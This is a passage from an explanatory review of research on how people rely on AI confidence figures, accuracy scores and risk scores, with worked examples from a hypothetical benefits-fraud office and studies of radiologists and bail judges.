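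In the middle stage, participants reported confidence in their own answer before they saw the AI's response to the same question, so any influence on that first report came from earlier questions. Their average confidence moved closer to the AI's; some people became more confident and others less. In the last stage, without the AI, their average confidence moved back slightly but remained closer to the AI's than at the start. The pattern was similar whether participants took the AI's advice or only watched it decide.

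As participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, it often became less realistic, because their accuracy did not improve. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made them more overconfident. More confident participants were slightly more accurate at the start, but not in the later stages. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorly calibrated self-confidence tended to reject more of its correct advice. A confident system may therefore make some people overconfident and less willing to accept its advice when it is right.

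Immediate feedback about whether answers were right weakened the effect. Among participants who received feedback, the gap between their own confidence and the AI's was no longer reliably smaller in the last stage than at the start. Every participant saw the AI's figures at some point, so the experiment does not show how much their confidence would have changed over 120 similar questions without those figures.

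Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists working with a model were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Eight of the 11 radiologists were in the best calibration category with the model's support, compared with two without it. The results may differ because these figures describe confidence in assisted answers. A radiologist who agrees with an accurate model has good reason to be more confident in that answer, but the model's confidence on one case doesn't justify more confidence about the next.

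### When the confidence is hidden in prose

Chatbot users usually see no confidence figure and must judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people questions with answers and explanations from one of three older language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o). Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities thus contained useful information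 about which answers to doubt, but participants got little of it from reading the explanations.

In a second set of experiments, 179 people read answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in an answer when its opening phrase expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

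The researchers then simulated a model that expresses its doubts accurately, by analysing only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most knew little about the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

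### Radiologists who underweighted the AI

Professionals can also give an accurate system too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both.

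The AI gave the probability that each patient had a particular abnormality. This conveys similar information to confidence in a recommendation, though the two are not quite the same. Confidence is high at 3% or 97% and very low at 50%. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists because many of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating patients with an abnormality from those without. Seeing its predictions reduced the average difference between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. Unfamiliarity with the AI is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the radiologists had read about its performance and seen its output for 50 example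 patients. Only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate.

Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others, so neither shows in the average. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure without them, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

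To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who combines both sources correctly. Their model uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. In the version of the model that best fitted their behaviour, the weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own judgement. For an ideal decision-maker, both would be 1.

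Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% (odds of 0.25), and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The correct odds are then 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the weights from the experiment, the odds are 9^0.26 × 0.25^0.88, or about 0.52, a probability of 34%.

Underweighting cannot by itself explain why the AI made some assessments worse, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still benefit. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray.

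Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of one, while the AI shows 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, the radiologist may treat it as further evidence of disease and raise the estimate. But if the AI's figure is based on the same shadow, it is just a slightly lower estimate from evidence the radiologist has already counted. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI showed between 20% and 60%, although the ideal decision-maker would have lowered them.

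These results describe typical behaviour, but 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same radiologists and found that, among similarly accurate ones, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiology data with another experiment, in which the AI gave recommendations without probabilities. In both, people shifted their beliefs towards the AI's advice, so the radiologists did use the AI, but not well enough to benefit overall.

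Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, for the system they tested, most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The experiment used past cases and a 2019 algorithm that used only the X-ray, so the result may differ with newer systems or in a working hospital.

If people discount a system's advice, exaggerating its confidence could in principle correct for this. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. But exaggeration would harm anyone who took the figure at face value, as many participants in the photograph experiment did, and it would require an organisation to mislead its own staff.

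### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure can help when it is calibrated for the cases it is applied to and varies enough to separate recommendations worth following from those worth checking. An organisation can test this with its own records. In the benefits office, only 180 of the 670 flags are right, so calibrated confidence figures would average about 27% across all the flags. A 90% figure could still be correct for a few flags, but if the average on the dashboard is 80%, the figures are far too high. The office should not expect its officials to notice this unless they can see how past claims turned out.

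The official also needs some way to improve on the system's judgement when its confidence is low. A confidence figure of 55% is more useful to someone who can telephone the claimant or check a payslip than to someone with no other information. The radiologists' difficulty with uncertain predictions suggests that an official should treat such a figure as a reason to look for new evidence, not as further evidence of fraud.

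An organisation could hide confidence figures whose calibration nobody has checked. Li and colleagues object that this would lose the benefits of showing uncertainty. Their experiments cannot show whether hiding the figures would be better, because every participant saw one.

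## Accuracy scores that describe the whole system

A benefits office's dashboard might show "95% accurate" above every flagged claim. This score measures the system's performance across all 10,000 claims it assessed, most of which an official reviewing flags never sees. The official could easily take it as the chance that the flag on the screen is right.

### What accuracy counts

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
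|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. Here the system correctly classifies 180 fraudulent and 9,310 honest claims, or 94.9% of the 10,000 claims. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 out of 670, or 27%. The other 490 flags (73%) are on honest claims.

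Accuracy can be so much higher than precision because fraud is rare. The system wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims (its false positive rate), but 5% of 9,800 is 490, more than twice the total number of fraudulent claims. Nearly all of the 94.9% comes from honest claims that the system did not flag. A program that never flagged any claim would classify about 98% of claims correctly, which is a higher accuracy score than this system's.

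The official reviews only the 670 flagged claims, so the relevant figure is precision. Someone who applies the "95% accurate" score to these claims will expect about one in 20 of the claimants to be honest, when nearly three in four are. The same score understates the system's accuracy on the 9,330 claims it did not flag, of which only 20 are fraudulent.

Accuracy can also stay almost the same while precision changes greatly. Suppose an office in another town uses the same system, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, but 10% of its claims are fraudulent. Accuracy there is 94.5%, and 67% of flags are correct. An official who moved between the two offices would see almost the same accuracy score on the dashboard, with no sign that the share of correct flags had changed.

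Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, cite a survey about four imagined applications, in which users gave more weight to recall than to precision when they judged whether a classifier was good enough. People seem to find claims like "catches 90% of fraud" attractive, but high recall is no substitute for precision, because a system could catch 100% of fraud by flagging everyone.

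### Base-rate neglect

The base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. In the benefits office, the base rate of fraud is 2%. Bayes' rule combines it with the system's error rates to give the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent:

probability of fraud given a flag = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × share of honest claims)

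= (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 = 27%

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The standard example is breast cancer screening (repeated in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. The answer surprises many people, including physicians, some of whom give the test's sensitivity (80%) instead.

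Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that over-reliance on AI is often the same mistake. They treat a system's recommendation as one piece of evidence, which a person over-relies on by ignoring how likely the conclusion was beforehand. An official might assume that fraud and honesty were equally likely before seeing the flag, which would put the probability of fraud after it at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. Or the official might confuse the chance that a fraudulent claim gets a flag with the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, and answer 90%. The first mistake gives almost exactly the figure on the dashboard, so the official would have no reason to suspect an error.

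Mikhaylova and colleagues also draw on older research showing that people given weak evidence become less sure of their conclusion but do not move it towards the base rate, even though Bayes' rule requires them to. If officials behave the same way, a warning that the system is unreliable may make them more hesitant but still leave them upholding flags, when they should start from the presumption that most claimants are honest.

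The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers have designed a screen to correct the error but have not yet tested it. The proposal fits fraud and rare diseases better than some other cases of over-reliance. In the faces experiment, half the faces were real and half synthetic, so participants would have been correct to treat the two as equally likely. The students in the flight simulator followed directives that a reliable gauge contradicted, so they failed to use evidence about the case itself.

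Von Felten and colleagues found that a system's bias and its users' neglect of base rates can reinforce each other. They asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two versions of a screening tool, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on the unbalanced version, while their reliance on the balanced version became more appropriate over time. The sample was small and included no clinicians, but a fraud system trained mostly on past investigations could have a similar imbalance.

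### How people respond to a stated accuracy

Most research on performance scores has tested only whether people follow a system more when they read that it is more accurate. Yin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments. In the first, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some participants read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 dates, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

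Before people saw the model's actual score, those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched at that stage, and only 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

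Two further experiments varied the model's score that participants saw halfway through. In the second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% still led to more switching than 60% when the model had just got all 20 predictions right, but not when it had got only 55% right. In the third, with 1,042 people, the observed score affected reliance whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy also affected reliance, even after a poor score, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had scored higher.

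Trusting observed results over a claimed accuracy score makes sense if the score comes from different cases, and developers usually measure accuracy on data that may not resemble an office's current work. But 20 cases are a small sample. A system that is right 80% of the time in the long run will, by chance, score below 70% or above 90% in about one in six samples of that size.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) added confidence figures to the same task in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. Each of the 1,224 participants saw a model with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%. Its confidence figures were either all between 50% and 80% or all above 80%. In the groups whose model went on to score 55%, higher confidence added 7.2 percentage points to participants' estimates of the chance that a prediction was right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it.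 A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% added only 2.7 points to those estimates, but increased switching to the model's prediction by 5.5 points. Once participants had seen the model's score on the first 20 dates, that score influenced their switching far more than the stated accuracy did, and confidence had no detectable effect.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. Their result is compatible with the experiments in which confidence labels strongly affected reliance, because those experiments compared high-confidence and low-confidence advice from one system, while theirs compared people whose model was generally confident with people whose model was generally not. An official may well pay little attention to a system's overall level of confidence and still treat a flag with 90% confidence differently from one with 60%.

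Even a very high stated accuracy had a modest effect. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) point out in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that people in the first speed-dating experiment agreed with about 75% of the model's predictions when they saw no accuracy figure, and with about 80% when told it was 90% or 95% accurate. The researchers wondered whether people did not understand the percentage, so they asked 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, another also saw that the system was 75% accurate, and a third saw the 75% with a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

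The groups did not differ reliably in how often they followed the system. Final accuracy was 54% with the advice alone and 55% with the percentage, but 48% with a comparison. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, also found no benefit. Participants rated familiar comparisons as more useful, though one said they did not trust weather forecasts either. Stating an accuracy of 75% had no effect, which fits the speed-dating results, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% had little effect. He and colleagues think that people overestimated their own ability at the task, which would explain why describing the system's ability more clearly did not help, but they did not measure this directly.

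### When nobody learns the outcome

In the speed-dating experiments, the researchers gave participants the model's score. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can work out an assistant's accuracy for themselves. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

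With this feedback, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two were about equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the chatbot at first, then less when they saw it make mistakes.

The earlier finding that observed accuracy outweighs stated accuracy therefore applies only when people can observe how accurate a system is, and using it every day is not enough. The questions were difficult (people in a preliminary test got 47% right), so participants had little chance of spotting a bad argument unaided. Likewise, officials who never learn how past claims turned out can judge the system only by the "95% accurate" on the dashboard.

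### One average, two groups

An official who knows the precision of the flags may still have the wrong figure for a particular claimant. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants have irregular earnings, and the system often flags ordinary changes in their income as concealment. Fraud is as common among them as among the other claimants, and the system catches 90% of it in both groups.

| | Steady earnings | Irregular earnings | Everyone |
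|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Honest claims flagged | 294 | 196 | 490 |
| Honest claims wrongly flagged | 3.3% | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 80.2% | 94.9% |
| Flags that are right | 36% | 8% | 27% |

An honest claimant with irregular earnings is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest claimant with steady ones. This hardly affects the overall accuracy because nine in ten claims come from people with steady earnings. But people with irregular earnings account for 214 of the 670 flags, so the overall accuracy is most misleading for almost a third of the official's cases. Only about one in 12 of those 214 flags is right.

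Such differences can arise when the training data include few members of a group, or when past decisions about them were worse. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a model that could repeat doctors' underdiagnosis of heart disease in women because it was trained on their records. The problem for women would be missed illness rather than false alarms, so an office needs to compare both kinds of error across groups.

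A separate figure for each group is still an average. The 8% is a reason to ask for payslips before stopping a payment, but it does not mean that a particular claimant with irregular earnings is almost certainly honest. An official who dismissed all 214 flags would miss 18 fraudulent claims. Figures for small groups are also less certain, because a few cases either way would change them noticeably.

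### The value of a track record

A system's record is often the best evidence a person has, and people lose accuracy by ignoring it. In the loan experiment, the system was right on seven of the ten applications, but participants averaged 52% even with its advice, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. Participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answers, and explanations of those answers did not raise it further.

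People can also do harm when they overrule an accurate system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When participants overrode its advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. With the AI's overall advice alone, they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions. Separate advice for each type of input, together with explanations, raised this to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. The improvement came from following the AI more often, and participants became no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

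Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that people should follow an 80% accurate system about 80% of the time. For a question with two possible answers, this is poor advice for anyone who cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. If they reject one recommendation in five at random, they will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, compared with 80% if they always follow the system.

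Raees and Papangelis object that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it, and that appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong. The objection is strongest when an organisation employs someone specifically to catch the system's mistakes, because a reviewer who always agrees catches none.

In the benefits office, the argument from track records supports doubting the flags. The system is right about 94.9% of all claims but only 27% of the claims that reach an official. Upholding every flag would produce 490 errors, compared with 180 from clearing every flag, though these counts treat a missed fraud and a wrongly stopped payment as equally serious. An official who ignores the 27% loses accuracy, as the loan participants did when they ignored the 70%.

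If the office counts a flag as correct whenever an official upholds it, every honest claim that an official wrongly rejects will raise the system's measured precision. Officials who defer to the system would then make its record look better, which would give their colleagues more reason to defer too. The office could avoid this by having investigators check a random sample of claims without seeing the flags.

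## Risk scores and the weight given to other values

An official who knows that 27% of flags are correct still has to decide whether a 27% chance of fraud is enough to stop a payment. A risk score helps predict fraud, but neither the score nor records of past claims can settle this question, because the official must also weigh how bad it is to leave an honest claimant without money against how bad it is to keep paying a fraudulent one.

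### From a probability to a decision

A threshold rule is the simplest way to combine the two. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. C1 is the cost of acting wrongly, here by suspending an honest claimant's payment, and C2 is the cost of wrongly failing to act, here by paying a fraudulent claim. Suspension is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. The expected cost of continuing to pay is p × C2. Suspension is the better choice when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

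suspend when p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If the office considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If it considers a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If it considers a missed fraud four times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. Officials with these three views could all agree that a claim has a 27% chance of being fraudulent, but only those with the third view would stop the payment.

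Choosing a ratio of four to one is a moral judgement that the risk score does not include. An office can measure some of the harm, such as the average overpayment, but it must still judge how much a month without rent money matters compared with that loss. The harm also differs between claimants. For a parent with no savings, a wrongful suspension might be ten times as bad as a missed fraud, which would raise the threshold to 0.91. An 85% risk would then justify suspending some claimants' payments but not this parent's.

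The rule simplifies the official's position by allowing only two actions, whereas an official can often ask for a payslip before taking either. It also puts every objection to a wrongful suspension on the same scale as lost money, and someone who thinks claimants have a right to fair treatment may not accept that.

Risk scores involve moral choices of their own, because somebody has to decide what the system will predict. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) examine COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The available data record who gets arrested, not who commits crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a system trained on arrests will exaggerate that group's risk. They argue that correcting for this need not make the system less accurate about crime itself, even if it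 predicts arrests less well. A judge who applies the threshold rule to such a score combines the chance of an arrest (p) with the cost of a crime (C2), so the two terms refer to different events.

### Separating the estimate from the weight

Governments that adopt risk scores usually assume that officials will estimate risk more accurately and balance it against other aims as they did before. Green and Chen (2021) made the first direct test of this assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They suspected that seeing a risk score would lead people to give risk more weight.

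Comparing decisions made with and without a score is not enough to test this. Suppose judges detain more people after a court introduces risk scores. The scores may have persuaded the judges that these defendants are more dangerous than they had thought, which is a change in p in the threshold rule. Or the judges may see the same danger as before but tolerate less of it, which is a change in the threshold. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know how risky the judge thought each defendant was.

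Green and Chen had some participants estimate risks and others make decisions about the same people, because asking the decision-makers to estimate risks first would have made them think about risk and spoiled the experiment. They recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from 2,140 participants. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, who could be released or detained. The rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which could be approved or rejected.

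Both settings involve competing aims. A court wants defendants to return for trial and commit no crimes before then, but detention takes away their liberty, makes it harder to prepare a defence and burdens their families. A government lender wants borrowers to repay, but the loans exist to help people on low incomes who cannot get affordable credit from a bank. The instructions explained these aims, and participants had to pass a comprehension test before starting.

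In each setting, the researchers randomly assigned about a quarter of participants to estimate the risk for 40 people and the rest to make decisions about 30. About half of each group saw a risk score beside each written profile. The scores came from models the researchers had trained on records of about 47,000 defendants and 45,000 borrowers. Each score appeared as a percentage, in steps of ten, with no recommended action.

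For each defendant and applicant, the researchers averaged the risk estimates of participants who had seen the score, and used the average as the perceived risk for decision-makers who had also seen it. They did the same for the participants and decision-makers who had not seen the score, then compared how the chance of detention or rejection rose with perceived risk in each condition. If scores changed only people's estimates, the two curves should match, so a defendant with a perceived risk of 40% would face the same chance of detention with or without a score. A gap between the curves would mean that people weighed the same risk differently when they saw a score.

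### What the scores changed

| | Defendants, no score | Defendants, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The scores made risk estimates more accurate in both settings. In the loans setting, they also lowered the average perceived risk by more than a third. Rejections should then have fallen sharply, but they stayed about the same. (The rise of one point could be due to chance.)

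Green and Chen found that the scores changed the curve differently in each setting. With loans, participants who saw scores were more cautious at every common level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without a score and an 18.8% chance with one. With defendants, the curve became steeper. Each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without scores and by 2.39 with them. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, but rose by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%.

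Participants who had seen risk scores gave risk more weight in their decisions, yet afterwards they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, so they seemed unaware of the change.

The study's best-known results come from simulations, in which the change in weighting increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points. The researchers built statistical models of participants' estimates and decisions and ran them 1,000 times on more than 4,000 defendants and applicants. In one version, simulated people estimated risk as participants who saw risk scores did, but weighed it as participants who saw no scores did. In the other, they did both as participants who saw scores did. The difference between the two versions isolates the effect of the change in weighting.

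| | Scores change estimates only | Scores also change weighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and white detention rates | 5.6 points | 7.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Loan applications rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% | 8.3 points |

The change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the racial gap widened. Black defendants had a higher perceived risk on average, so they gained less from a steeper curve that favoured people at low risk. The new weighting also reduced detention among defendants who would have returned to court without a new arrest, from 27.4% to 24.2%. Whether the change was an improvement overall depends on how much a wider racial gap matters compared with less detention.

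The 8.3 points are more a missed benefit than a loss. The simulated rejection rate was 22.2% without any scores and 23.2% with them. More accurate estimates alone would have cut the rate to 14.9%, but the extra caution cancelled that entire gain.

The design's weak point is that nobody measured the decision-makers' own estimates of risk. Participants who estimated risk could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the scores, but those who made decisions had no such bonus. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the reassuring loan scores, they would have thought applicants riskier than the researchers assumed, and some of their apparent caution would come from a higher estimate of risk rather than from giving risk more weight. The steeper curve for defendants could also arise because a shared score probably makes individual estimates more alike. The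 average would then describe each decision-maker better, which by itself would strengthen the measured link between perceived risk and detention. Green and Chen report ruling out a related explanation, that scores made people more confident in their estimates.

The participants were also not officials. They spent about 19 minutes on the task, and nobody's liberty or home depended on their answers. Green and Chen cite research in which many of the same influences affected judges, financial professionals and the public, including how a question frames gains and losses. But professionals may already have firm views about how much risk to accept, and some do not use the scores at all. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool they described as useless.

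### Poor and affluent defendants

An experiment suggests that risk information can also change how judges interpret other facts in a case. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written account of a man convicted of a drug offence. The judges could sentence him to probation, jail or prison. Some versions described him as a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and others as a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions included the results of a risk assessment, which were the same for both men. Each judge read only one version.

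Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the article, gives the probability that judges chose jail or prison:

| | No risk information | Risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man when they had no risk information, but more lenient towards the affluent man when they did. Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal as a shift in judges' attention between two purposes of a sentence, from blame for the past offence to the risk of future ones. On this account, judges may treat poverty as a partial excuse when they are thinking about blame, but as a reason to expect more offences when they are thinking about risk.

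The average across the two defendants was about 53% in both conditions. A court that monitored only its overall incarceration rate would therefore have concluded that the risk assessment had no effect.

The experiment cannot show whether judges gave risk more weight or estimated a higher risk from the same assessment when the defendant was poor, a distinction Green and Chen's design was meant to draw. Skeem and colleagues think judges may have done the second as well. They had not expected the reversal, and only about 85 judges read each version, so the finding needs to be replicated. They also chose a case in which either probation or incarceration would have been reasonable, and warn that the effect is probably weaker in a courtroom, where judges have more information and meet the defendant.

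### Labels and recommended actions

The scores in Green and Chen's experiment were percentages, with no advice attached. Many systems in use sort scores into bands such as "low risk" and "high risk", and some attach a recommended action to each band. Two people with almost the same score can then receive different labels and recommendations.

Kentucky's bail system has let researchers study these effects separately. The state has used formal pretrial risk assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. From March 2011, court officers filled in a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 were "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". The officers described the case to a judge by telephone and could give the risk band but not the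 points. The judge then decided within a few minutes whether the defendant would have to put up money to leave jail.

In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands. It made no recommendation for the high band and did not change the checklist. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

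Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 of these cases in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk band, so part of the rise could come from judges who had previously ignored it.

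The cut-offs between bands help separate the effect of the label from that of the recommendation. Defendants with 5 and 6 points received different labels but, under the new law, the same recommendation. Those just on the "low" side of this cut-off were 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, which is an estimate of the label's own effect. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, or about 80% as large, so Albright infers that judges were already using the bands in about 80% of cases.

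Both the label and the recommendation changed between scores of 13 and 14. The difference in the share of defendants who received lenient bail on either side of that line grew from 6.5 percentage points before the law to 12.7 after it. Albright attributes most of this 6.2-point increase to the recommendation. After allowing for judges who had not used the bands before, the recommendation's estimated effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Just above the line, 16% of defendants received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased leniency in such borderline cases by roughly 30% to 40%.

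Further evidence comes from people arrested for minor offences who scored zero points. Judges could tell without a label that these defendants were low risk, and were already releasing 66% of them without money bail. After the law, that share rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges learned almost nothing new about these defendants from the recommendation, so better predictions are unlikely to explain the increase.

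The Kentucky recommendation also shows that choosing a cut-off can be a policy decision. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail, while the recommendation covered 90%. Albright calculates that to preserve the existing level of leniency, the recommendation would have had to apply only to scores below 4, instead of below 14. The checklist would have ranked defendants in the same order with either cut-off, but by choosing 14, the legislature was telling judges to accept more risk to keep people out of jail.

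These effects concern bail conditions. Requiring money bail less often does not necessarily mean fewer people in jail, since some defendants would have paid. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk assessments in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### The cost of going against advice

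Albright explains the Kentucky results by arguing that a recommendation changes who gets blamed for a mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the error is visible, but judges are rarely criticised for detaining someone unnecessarily, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if free. This gives judges a personal reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release weakens that reason, because a judge can point out that the legislature advised it. Albright cites judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

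A recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect. When a defendant in Milwaukee killed someone after being released on low bail, the district attorney faced calls to be removed, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who could not imagine letting someone go after a system had labelled them high risk.

The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because nobody measured what judges feared. Some may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to decide how much risk to accept, and others because overriding it took slightly more effort. Evidence from elections supports the blame explanation more strongly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations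 to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election makes a mistake more damaging to the judge without making the defendant more dangerous.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Preferences are recommendation-dependent when the advice changes how bad a mistake feels to the person deciding, as well as what that person believes. A mistake may feel worse because of audits or public criticism. The reason may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and may measure a loss from the recommended action.

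The model adds this extra cost to the threshold rule. Suppose the benefits system recommends suspension. An official who clears the claim will face an additional cost, D, if it turns out to be fraudulent. The official's threshold is now:

suspend when p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2 + D)

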